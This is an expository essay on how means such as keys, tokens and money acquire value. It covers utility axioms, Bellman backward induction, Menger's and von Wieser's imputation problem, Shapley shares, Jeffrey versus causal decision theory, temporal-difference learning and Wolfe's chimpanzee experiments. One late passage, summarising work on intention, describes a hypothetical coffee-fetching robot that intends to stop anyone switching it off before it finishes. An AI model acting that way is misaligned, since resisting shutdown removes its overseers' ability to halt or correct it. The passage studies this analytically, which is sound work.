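# How means such as keys and money come to be valued, and whether expected utility theory can represent it

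## Means, ends and the basics of utility theory

A key to a locked chest is worth having because of what the chest contains. The metal itself is of little use, but a person who wants the jewels inside will search for the key, pay for it and mind losing it. People value tools, tickets, vouchers and banknotes in the same way. Philosophers call this instrumental value, meaning the value a thing has for an agent because of what it leads to. An agent here is anything that chooses, whether a person, an animal or a program. Decision theory, economics and the psychology of learning all have accounts of how wanting an end leads to wanting the means, but these accounts may not agree.

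The key has instrumental value, which depends on what it can be used to get. If a thief empties the chest overnight, the key still turns the lock in the morning, but there is no longer any point in having it. The jewels may be different. If their owner simply likes to look at them, they have final value for her, which is the value a thing has for an agent for its own sake. If she plans to sell them, their value is instrumental too, and we can ask the same question about whatever she would buy.

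### Where the chain stops

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the traditional argument, which goes back to Aristotle, that something must be good in itself. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If everything good owed its goodness to something else, nothing would explain why any of it is good.

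The American pragmatist John Dewey held that an end in one setting is a means in another, so no timeless list of ends is possible. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is instrumental. These objections matter less for the study of means than they might seem to. To explain why someone wants a key on Tuesday, we need only assume that she treats something else that day as worth having without asking what it is for. She need not always treat it that way, and it need not be morally good.

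Instrumental value adds nothing to the total value of the chain. If the key is valuable because of the jewels, a person who owns both the key and a chest of jewels does not have twice the value of the jewels. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a long chain from A to Z, where no value would be lost if someone found a shorter route that skipped some of the letters. Similarly, if a locksmith opens the chest for free, the key becomes worthless but its owner is no worse off.

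Philosophers also disagree about what to count when a means has several effects. On one view, a medicine that cures a headache and ruins a kidney is both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad. On another, it is instrumentally good only if its effects are good overall. Some would count what a thing prevents, since an aspirin that stops a pain still seems worth taking even if it causes nothing pleasant. Decision theorists mostly avoid this disagreement by comparing everything that would happen with the thing to everything that would happen without it.

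An owner who has not yet heard about the theft goes on guarding her key. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, separates the value a thing has from the way people value it. Penicillin, in her example, had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew what it could do. The owner, by contrast, values her key as a means when it is no longer a means to anything. A theory of choice has to use her beliefs about the key, since they guide what she does. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly treat the desire for a hammer as dependent on belief. A person who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture has a derived desire, which rests on a basic desire (to have the picture up) and a belief (that a hammer is needed). If the person stops believing that a hammer is needed, the derived desire goes away, even though the person's ends have not changed.

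### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Writers often use "intrinsic value" as the opposite of "instrumental value". Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that this conflates two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing for its own sake (final) and valuing it for the sake of something else (instrumental). The second is between value a thing has in itself (intrinsic) and value it gets from another source (extrinsic).

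Something can have final value, meaning that it is valued for its own sake, without that value being intrinsic. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers may treasure the dress for its own sake, but they do so because of its history, and they would not care about an identical dress from the same maker. One might object that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that a wish for such a connection may be part of what causes the attitude, but they deny that this makes the attitude instrumental, because the admirer does not find the dress useful for anything. That seems right as far as it goes, though an observer would find it hard to tell such an admirer from someone who wants the dress for the feeling it gives.

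Korsgaard gives the examples of mink coats and "gorgeously enamelled frying pans", which people may choose partly for their own sakes, on condition that they are useful. If she is right, people can want something as an end partly because it is a means.

Langton describes a case that the scheme leaves out. A man who cherishes his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects. She therefore uses "instrumental" only for valuing a thing for its effects, and treats this as one kind of extrinsic valuing among others. The narrower sense suits keys and money. It also allows for Langton's miser, who has something of instrumental value and values it for its own sake.

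### Objects and outcomes

People ordinarily assign value to objects, as when they say that a key is worth fifty pounds or that a car is worth less than it was. Utility theory, the branch of decision theory that measures preference with numbers, assigns those numbers to outcomes and lotteries instead. An outcome is a complete description of what happens, as far as the agent cares about it, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Most of the difficulties about the value of means come from this difference.

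*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who wants tea. She wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not satisfy her. She wants a state of the world, even though she names a thing when she asks for it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept this for preference, agreeing that to prefer an apple to an orange is to prefer having or eating the apple. They resist extending it to all value, because people also cherish, protect and admire things, and those attitudes do seem to be directed at objects. It would be odd to translate admiration for a wilderness into approval of the fact that it exists; if its existence is good, that is presumably because the wilderness is good. Utility theory may therefore leave out a kind of valuing, but the point about preference is the one that matters for the theory of choice.

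Economists have often instead defined utility over bundles of goods. The lecture notes illustrate a problem with this using Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red, and soon afterwards refuses a pound to swap it for the blue. If utilities are assigned to the mugs, her behaviour makes no sense, because she should not have been undecided if the red mug has the higher utility, and she should take the pound if the two are equal. Her behaviour can make sense if utilities are assigned to outcomes, because "keeping the blue mug I never gave up" and "giving up the red mug for the blue" can then differ in utility. But this also lets a theorist excuse almost any choice by describing the outcomes finely enough.

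The key is harder to treat as an outcome than the mug. "Having the key" is not an outcome, because it leaves open nearly everything the owner cares about: whether she finds the chest, whether the jewels are still there, whether she already has a second key. We can give such a half-described state a utility by averaging over the ways it might turn out. In an exercise from the same notes, a person wants to win the lottery in order to travel. Winning and travelling has utility 10, winning without travelling has utility 0, and she thinks it 90 per cent likely that she will travel if she wins. The utility of winning is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Unlike the 10, this 9 depends on how likely she thinks she is to travel if she wins.

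### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the numbers for outcomes from preferences between lotteries. Their theorem assumes four conditions, or axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in modern form.

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
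- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

Each of these axioms has critics. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in having no view about how they compare. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A ends up where she began, minus the fee. Critics of continuity object that no chance of winning ten dollars is worth a risk of death. The standard reply is that they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar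 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. Independence, the axiom that matters most for means, rests on the idea that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect which one is preferred.

In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how strong these preferences are by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This is the lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, independence requires that she also prefer a coin toss between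 Cardiff and Amsterdam (expected utility 0.5) to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam (0.375).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok must move to 4. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But it is meaningless to call Bangkok four times as good as Amsterdam, or to ask whether Cardiff is better for one traveller than for another.

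The theorem assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances, so the intermediate stages do not matter. A means, such as a key, is also an intermediate stage, but a person who has just received one still has choices to make. Preferences over keys can therefore violate independence even when preferences over outcomes do not.

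The theorem also leaves open whether the agent reasons from ends to means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that expected utility theory appears to contain two pieces of advice, to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to one's ends, and that the theorems make them look like one. But there are many ways to be consistent. Someone who ranks keys by colour, and lotteries over keys by the chance of getting a red one, satisfies all four axioms, yet if she wants the jewels, she has not preferred the means to her end.

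### Choices that follow one another

A key matters only as part of a sequence in which the agent gets the key, opens the lock and then takes the jewels. The vocabulary for such sequences of choices comes largely from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from the good and bad results of their actions. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation, ideally complete enough that knowing the past would not help predict what comes next. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads, perhaps only with some probability, to another state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is a number that measures how good a state or step is in itself.

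The *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward. Later reward usually counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. For a state *s* and a policy π,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi\,\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, $r_2$ the reward for the one after, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the probability-weighted average.

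For example, an agent might be in a row of three rooms with a kitchen at the end. Stepping into the kitchen ends the walk and brings a reward of 10, no other step brings any reward, and γ is 0.9. If the agent's policy is to walk towards the kitchen, the nearest room has a value of 10, the middle one 9 and the farthest 8.1. Every room has a value of 0 if the agent always stays put. The rooms have only instrumental value, because being in them earns no reward. If the middle room were pleasant to sit in, its number would combine final and instrumental value, and nobody could separate the two from the number alone.

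Reward thus corresponds roughly to final value, and the value function includes whatever a state leads to. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions that some decision theorists use "value function" only for the utilities of complete outcomes, which is nearly the opposite. Reinforcement learning assigns a value to the state of holding the key in a given room with the chest still locked. Like utility theory, it assigns no value to the key itself.

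An agent that maximises expected discounted reward is maximising expected utility over whole sequences of states, where the utility of each sequence is its discounted total reward. But an agent can maximise expected utility over sequences without maximising expected discounted reward. For example, a diner may want the best course to come last, and a sum of rewards for separate courses can't represent that preference unless the description of each state includes the earlier courses.

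These terms let us separate four questions about the key that are easy to confuse. The first is how much the key is worth, given what is in the chest and how its owner would best use it. This is a matter of derivation, and the question has an answer even if nobody works it out. The second is how a person or a rat comes to want the key, which is a question for psychology, and the answer may involve no derivation. The third is whether an agent's preferences over keys fit the four axioms. The fourth is whether an agent whose preferences do not fit them has made a mistake, which still has to be shown.

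## Working out the worth of a means from its ends

Suppose a chest of jewels is worth 10 units of utility to its owner if she gets it open, and nothing if she does not. The lock is stiff, so with the key she has a 0.8 chance of opening it. Without the key, she has a 0.1 chance of forcing the lid. Her expected utility is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8 with the key and 0.1 × 10 = 1 without it. The key is worth the difference, 7 units.

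In general, an object's worth to an agent is the expected utility of the best plan she could follow with it, minus that of the best plan she could follow without it:

$$W(x) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{plans with } x} EU(p) \;-\; \max_{p \,\in\, \text{plans without } x} EU(p)$$

The probabilities are the agent's own, so the key is still worth 7 to an owner who has not heard that a thief has emptied her chest.

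The key's worth depends on what else she has. If she can't lose the first key, a second, identical one is worth 0, because her chance of opening the chest is 0.8 either way. If she has a one-in-ten chance of losing each key, independently, one key gives her 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 and two give her 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 1 = 7.93, so the spare is worth 0.63.

The key's worth also depends on what she would do without it. Suppose a locksmith will open the chest for a fee that costs her 3 units. Without the key, her best plan is to try forcing the lid and call him if that fails, which is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. With the key, she calls him only if it sticks, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. The key is therefore worth 9.4 − 7.3 = 2.1, down from 7, although it is as likely to open the lock as before.

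An object's worth can't be negative if the agent is free to leave it unused, since she can then still follow any plan that was open to her without it. The exception is when owning the object has effects of its own, as a key might by attracting burglars. Whatever scale we use for utility, the key is worth seven tenths of the difference in utility between a shut chest and an open one.

### Passing value back along a chain

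The owner may need something else to get the key. Suppose she has only a blank, and an apprentice has an even chance of cutting it into a working key. Holding the blank then has a value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, against 1 without it, so the blank is worth 3.5. Now suppose she has only a coin, which will buy a blank if the shop is open, as it is four days in five. Holding the coin has a value of 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8, so the coin is worth 2.8. We don't have to consider the jewels again to value the coin, because the value of holding a blank already takes them into account.

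In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman put this step into a general equation. For an agent who follows the best policy from state *s* onward,

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{*}(s') \,\bigr]$$

For each action *a*, the agent considers every state *s′* that might come next. She adds the reward *r* for the step to the discounted value of *s′*, multiplies the total by the probability of *s′*, and sums the results over all these states. The value of *s* is the highest sum that any action gives. The figures for the blank and the coin come from this equation with the discount factor γ set to 1, so delay does not reduce the value of a reward.

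Each state's value depends on the values of later states, so the agent starts at the end and works back to the present, a method called backward induction. If she can return to earlier states, there may be no last step to start from. If γ is below 1, she can instead start with any guess and apply the equation to all the states repeatedly until the values settle. An agent may also learn such values from experience, without these calculations.

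The maximum in the equation matters whenever someone has a choice of what to do next. Suppose the coin would also buy a lunch worth 3. Eating lunch and then trying to force the lid gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is more than the 3.8 from going after the key. The coin is now worth 3, and its owner should spend it on lunch rather than the blank.

Economists had described the backward step in words about eighty years before Bellman. Carl Menger, in *Principles of Economics* (1871), called goods that satisfy needs directly "goods of first order", and those that help produce them goods of higher order. Friedrich von Wieser, in *Natural Value* (1889), illustrated the ranking with bread. Flour and the baker's labour are goods of the second order, and wheat and the miller's labour are goods of the third.

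Menger wrote that, in practice, people valuing a good consider only the services it will render them, which they would have to forgo if they did not have it. This is close to the with-and-without rule. He was arguing against the view that goods get their value from whatever went into making them. That view can't explain the value of land or labour, he pointed out, because nobody makes these out of other goods. It is also wrong about products, because a diamond is worth the same whether someone stumbled on it or spent a thousand days digging for it.

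On Menger's theory, the goods used to make a product get their value from the value people expect the product to have when it is ready. Someone who owns saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal may have gunpowder in three months, so the worth of these materials depends on what gunpowder is expected to be worth then, whatever it is worth today. Equipment for making artificial ice may be valuable in winter, even though ice itself is worthless then. The Bellman equation similarly uses the value of the next state to work out the value of the current one.

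Menger also saw that people need not calculate all the way to the final end each time. A good of higher order gets its importance from the needs it finally serves, but people measure its value by the expected value of the next good down. Von Wieser gives the example of a farmer who values a field by its crop without asking which wants the crop will satisfy, because the crop's value already reflects them. He adds that the field should be valued by the best crop the farmer could expect from it, which corresponds to the maximum in Bellman's equation. He also explains that air is useful but has no value because another atom replaces any that is lost from over the field, which is the same reason the second key was worth 0.

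### The key and the map

Now suppose the chest is buried, and its owner needs a map to find it and a key to open it. If both work perfectly, together they are worth 10, but either one alone is useless, so she loses 10 if she loses either one. The with-and-without rule therefore gives each a worth of 10, for a total of 20, although together they will bring her only 10.

Economists call the problem of dividing a joint result among the things that produced it *imputation*. Menger approached it by asking what the owner would lose without one of the items. He noted that goods used together usually depend on each other less than the key and the map do. Land still yields something without manure, and a farmer who loses a horse can move another from other work.

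The problem remains even when the goods can be used in other combinations, as von Wieser showed with an example. Three goods produce 10 when combined in the best way. If their owner splits them up, each adds 3 to the output of some other group. If she loses one, she no longer gets the 10 but can get 6 by using the other two elsewhere, so her net loss is 4. Under Menger's rule, each good is therefore worth 4 and the three together are worth 12, but no arrangement of them produces more than 10. Von Wieser traced the excess to the one extra unit that the best combination produces over the alternatives, which Menger's rule counts three times, once for each good.

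Von Wieser also objected to how Menger's rule treats two people who are in the same position and have the same best plan, but one of whom has a better fallback if the plan fails. Under the rule, the person with the poorer fallback values her goods more highly, which von Wieser thought absurd. It seems reasonable if the question is how carefully to guard the goods, because she would lose more. The total of 12 comes from mistakenly adding up three values, each of which assumes that the other two goods stay where they are. It doesn't show an error in the rule, which still gives 10 when applied to all three goods at once.

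Von Wieser wanted the shares to add up to the total return because he thought that any business, and even a communist state, has to know what each machine and each worker contributes in order to decide what to cut when returns fall short. But deciding whether to add or remove a machine means comparing the total return with and without it. Shares that sum to the total are needed mainly when several owners have to divide the return between them.

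His own solution was to look at all the combinations in which the goods appear. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the contributions of three goods, and three combinations of them yield known amounts, then

$$x + y = 100, \qquad 2x + 3z = 290, \qquad 4y + 5z = 590$$

and the only solution is *x* = 40, *y* = 60, *z* = 70. He thought that people do this roughly all the time. If an artist makes an admired vessel out of pewter, we credit most of its value to the artist, because we know that pewter otherwise goes into cheap household articles.

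The method gives no answer for the key and the map. Von Wieser's example was a hunter with one cartridge left and a tiger about to spring. The rifle and the cartridge are together worth 100, the value of a successful shot, but we know only that *x* + *y* = 100. In a footnote, von Wieser concedes that his principle fails when two goods that have only one use belong to the same group, though he expected such cases to be rare. Too many equations are also a problem. If someone found that *x* and *z* together yield 120, no values would fit, since 40 + 70 is 110. The equations are consistent only if each good contributes the same amount in every combination, but the key contributes 10 with the map and nothing without it.

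Another Austrian economist, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, suggested valuing replaceable goods first, at their replacement cost, and assigning the rest of the total value to the irreplaceable ones. If anyone can buy or sell a copy of the map for 2, the owner is 2 worse off if she loses the map. She is 8 worse off if she loses the key, since she can still sell the map, and the two figures now add up to 10. Markets thus remove much of the difficulty, but as von Wieser objected, Böhm-Bawerk's method doesn't help when both things are irreplaceable.

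The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide the total in every case. He was studying games in which players gain by forming coalitions, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his measure as what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. To apply it to objects, imagine them arriving one at a time, with every order equally likely, and average what each adds on arrival. If the key comes first it adds nothing, and if it comes second it adds 10, so its share is 5. The map's share is also 5. For a set *N* of *n* objects, where *v(S)* is the worth of a subset *S*, the share of object *i* is

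$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

*The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, motivates the formula with a case like the key and the map. When every member of a group is essential, each one contributes the group's total value, so they can't all receive as much as they contribute. The argument for Shapley's split is that it alone meets the conditions listed in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*. The shares of the members who matter must add up to the total. Members who play interchangeable roles must get equal shares. If two games are added together, each member's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two.

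| | Worth of the whole set | Worth of each, by subtraction | Sum of those | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and map | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Von Wieser's three goods | 10 | 4 | 12 | 3⅓ |
| Two identical keys to one chest | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3½ |

If we accept Shapley's conditions, a fair division of the jewels gives 5 each to the owner of the key and the owner of the map. But what a buyer should pay for either item depends on how likely she is to have the other. Someone who already has the map should pay up to 10 for the key, and someone who has no map and no hope of getting one should pay nothing. A buyer should pay up to 5 for the key only if she thinks she has an even chance of having the map.

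Valuing each thing by subtraction and adding up the results overstates the worth of things that need each other and understates the worth of things that can replace each other. The total is correct when the things serve separate ends, or when their owner can buy and sell them at fixed prices. Otherwise, no list of values for single objects can be added up to give the worth of every collection, so an agent has to value each collection as a whole.

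### Good news and useful things

Philosophers often use a different formula, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. It assigns a desirability to any proposition, such as "I have the key", by averaging over the ways in which the proposition could be true. If exactly one of S₁, …, Sₙ must hold, then

$$U(A) = \sum_{i} \mathrm{Cr}(S_i \mid A)\; U(A \wedge S_i)$$

where Cr(Sᵢ | A) is how strongly the agent believes Sᵢ on the supposition that A is true. One can think of U(A) as a measure of how pleased she would be to learn A. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who would like a picnic to be in Alder Park, would settle for Buckeye Park and dislikes Cedar Park. If she thinks Buckeye unlikely, then hearing that Cedar is ruled out is nearly as good as hearing that the picnic will be in Alder. The probabilities have to be conditional on A,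 because otherwise anything improbable would get a desirability near zero just for being improbable.

The formula applies to means and ends alike. Suppose someone has two basic desires, to be free of pain and to be admired. The same notes give her utilities of 5 for being admired without pain, 1 for being admired and in pain, 0 for neither, and −5 for being in pain and not admired. She is 90 per cent sure of being admired if she is in pain, but only 5 per cent sure if she is not. Being in pain has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and being free of pain has 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. She would therefore rather learn that she is in pain, even though she wants to be free of pain for its own sake.

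Jeffrey's formula works well for a key that opens something, but it can overvalue, as a means, a key that opens nothing. Suppose a woman is about to look in a drawer in her late aunt's house. If she finds an old key there, she will be 60 per cent sure that her aunt left her the chest, and if not, only 10 per cent sure. The aunt replaced the lock years ago, so the old key opens nothing, and whoever inherits the chest will receive it unlocked. If the jewels are worth 10, the formula gives 6 for the key's being there and 1 for its not being there. Finding the key would be good news, but the key is worth nothing as a means, since no plan goes better with it than without it.

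Causal decision theorists correct the formula by using probabilities that do not shift with the supposition:

$$U_{c}(A) = \sum_{i} \mathrm{Cr}(K_i)\; U(A \wedge K_i)$$

Each Kᵢ is a hypothesis about what A cannot affect, including how the outcomes that matter would depend on A. Suppose the niece thinks there is one chance in ten that the drawer contains a key. Her overall confidence that she owns the chest is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. The corrected formula gives 1.5 whether or not the key is there, so the difference is 0. For the working key in the first example, it gives 8 with the key and 1 without it, so the difference is still 7.

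Jeffrey's followers can reply that the niece will make no mistake in practice. Once she has opened the drawer she has the news, and throwing the key away will not make her any less likely to own the chest. That is true, but in other cases the choice is itself evidence. If people who have inherited chests also tend to like buying old keys, then buying a useless one at a market is good news about one's inheritance. Jeffrey's formula can count that in favour of buying it, while a causal theorist would call it a waste of money. Philosophers still disagree about which formula should guide choice in such cases, but the causal one is better for measuring instrumental value because it counts only what a thing leads to.

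*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds the causal reading into a model of choice. The agent believes that a set of equations determines each variable from other variables, and she acts by setting a variable to a chosen value, which overrides its equation. If she puts a key in the drawer herself, the key's presence no longer depends on what her aunt did, so it is no evidence about the chest.

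The agent may have the wrong equations, and experience will not always correct them. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe expects. By the with-and-without rule, the ritual is enormously valuable to the tribe, but it has never observed what happens without the ritual.

### Reasons for acting and good tools

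Subtraction gives the key a worth whether or not anyone acts, but it does not identify which effects of an action were the agent's reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention that does. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for her, had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. He would not have started the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

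The formal version uses a causal influence model, a diagram of what affects what, with separate nodes for the agent's decision, for chance events and for utility. Suppose the agent follows policy π. She intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables *Y* if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum U\Bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Bigl[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi \mid W}}\Bigr]$$

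and no smaller set would do. On the right-hand side she follows π̂, but in the circumstances *W* the variables in *Y* take the values that π would have given them.

For example, the owner of the chest might stop at a shop for the key, which lowers her utility by 1, and then go to the chest. Her expected utility is 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 1 for going straight to the chest. If going straight there also gave her the key, its expected utility would be 8, which is at least 7, so she intends to get the key. Stopping at the shop also rings the bell over the door. If going straight to the chest rang the bell too, its expected utility would still be 1, which is less than 7, so ringing the bell is a side effect.

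Requiring that no smaller set would be enough allows for people who act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help others, to look generous and to save tax, when none of these reasons would be enough on its own. They intend all three results, but not the newsletter that the charity sends them afterwards.

Ward and colleagues also apply the idea to a robot that fetches coffee. It intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed anyway. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path in the diagram leads from her decision through that outcome to her utility. An earlier formal account of instrumental goals, by Everitt and co-authors, has the same requirement. Such a path is not enough to show intention, since the bell might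 lie on one if its ringing made some trivial difference to her. The definition also does not separate means from ends, because the robot intends both the beans and the coffee. To call the beans an instrumental goal, we have to add that the robot wants them only for the coffee.

Subtraction also doesn't measure how good a tool is at its job. If the chest is empty, the key is worth nothing, but it may still be an excellent key. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called this instrumental goodness, and *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) develops his account. An instrument is good or poor only relative to a purpose, so the same knife may be excellent for opening parcels and poor for something else. Given the purpose, some observable property makes one instrument better than another. For chopping vegetables that property is sharpness,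 and anyone can rank knives by sharpness without wanting any vegetables.

Von Wright also distinguished a poor instrument, which does not serve its purpose well, from a bad one, which may serve it perfectly but have unwanted side effects, as when someone opens a parcel with a knife he has stolen. Subtraction combines both defects, the importance of the purpose and the quality of the alternatives into a single number. An agent needs that number to decide what to do, but she cannot tell from it whether to look for a sharper knife or one that isn't stolen.

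In place of sharpness, van Berkel and colleagues propose a property that applies to any instrument, its record of success in the agent's own experience. An action counts as an instrument for a purpose if it has worked at least once and the agent expects it to work again, and as an excellent one if it has never failed. This record can mislead when the sample is small, since a beginner who hits the bullseye with his first dart has a perfect record. Ranking instruments only against each other is also a problem, because holding a lottery ticket then counts as the best available means of winning the lottery simply by being the only one. Van Berkel and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum rate of success to rule such cases out. Subtraction needs no extra rule here, because it makes the ticket worth the tiny chance of winning multiplied by the utility of the prize.

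## Stored value: learning that a token or tool is worth having

The owner of the chest can work out what her key is worth because she knows what it opens. Animals and people also come to want useful things without calculating their worth. If a click has always come just before food, a hungry rat will learn to press a lever that produces only the click, at least for a while. Psychologists call food a primary reinforcer because it strengthens the behaviour that leads to it without earlier training. The click is a conditioned reinforcer, which strengthens behaviour only after it has reliably come before something the rat already wanted.

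The rat now has a stored value for the click, which is a worth it learned from past experience and uses without working out what the click will lead to today. A key, tool or banknote can acquire a stored value in the same way.

### How value moves back from the food to the key

The standard mathematical account of this learning is the temporal-difference rule, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The agent keeps a number *V(s)* for each state *s*, as its current estimate of the value function. Whenever it moves from *s* to a new state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it adjusts the number for the state it has just left:

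$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\bigr]$$

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, which is what the agent got (the reward plus the discounted value of the new state) minus what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose an agent repeatedly picks up a key, opens a door with it and walks through to some food. Opening the door takes the agent from the state "holding the key" to the state "door open" and brings no reward. Walking through the door brings food worth 10. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both states start with a value of 0.

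On the first trip, the agent goes from "holding the key" to the door, whose value is still 0, so the key's value stays at 0. The agent then finds the food, and the door's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second trip, the key leads to a door with a value of 5, so the key's value rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. The agent finds the food again, and the door's value rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5.

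| Trip | Value of holding the key | Value of the open door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| After many trips | 9 | 10 |

Value moves back one link per trip. If the agent first had to buy the key with a coin, the value of holding the coin would stay at 0 for two trips and reach only 1.01 on the third. In a chain of ten links, the value at the start would not change until the tenth trip.

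The rule also explains how the key can reward behaviour. After three trips, holding the key has a value of 4.5. Suppose the agent is in a room with a value of 0, lifts a cushion and finds the key underneath. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 0 = 4.05, which is positive even though no food has arrived. An agent that repeats actions that led to a positive error will lift cushions again.

The agent has a number for each state, but no record that the key opens the door or that there is food behind it, so it never represents why the key is good. It could have learned the same value, 4.5, for a key to a water tank. An agent has to know how likely each possible next state is to use Bellman's equation, but only has to notice which state came next to use the temporal-difference rule. The two methods give the same values in this example, 10 and 9.

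However, the 9 is the value of *holding* the key, and the key's worth by the with-and-without rule may be much lower. If the agent could also climb in through a window, so that standing there without the key had a value of 7, the key would be worth only 2, but the stored value of holding it would still be 9. An agent that guarded its possessions according to their stored values would be too protective of things it could easily do without.

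### Working for poker chips

In the 1930s John Wolfe, a young psychologist at Yale, tested whether chimpanzees would work for something they could not eat. *Payday for Primates* (Natural History, 1947) recounts that he trained six of them to use a vending machine that delivered one grape for each white poker chip. Brass slugs also fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the animals were equally eager to grab chips and slugs, but within a few days all six could tell the two apart. Three females who shared a cage fought over the chips and left the slugs on the floor.

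Wolfe then gave them a second machine, with a heavy handle that released a chip each time they lifted it. They lifted it as readily for chips as they had for grapes. A male called Moos earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle. The animals did no work when the machine contained slugs, which shows that they were not working just for something small and round to hold.

The chimpanzees differed in how long they would wait to spend their chips. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once, but he stopped if he had to hold his chips for an hour. Moos and Bimba kept working for chips they could not spend until the next day. In the temporal-difference rule, this would appear as a difference in γ. If each minute counts as a step and γ is 0.9, an hour's delay reduces the value of a grape from 10 to about 0.02, which would explain why Velt stopped working. For Moos and Bimba,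 γ would have to be very close to 1.

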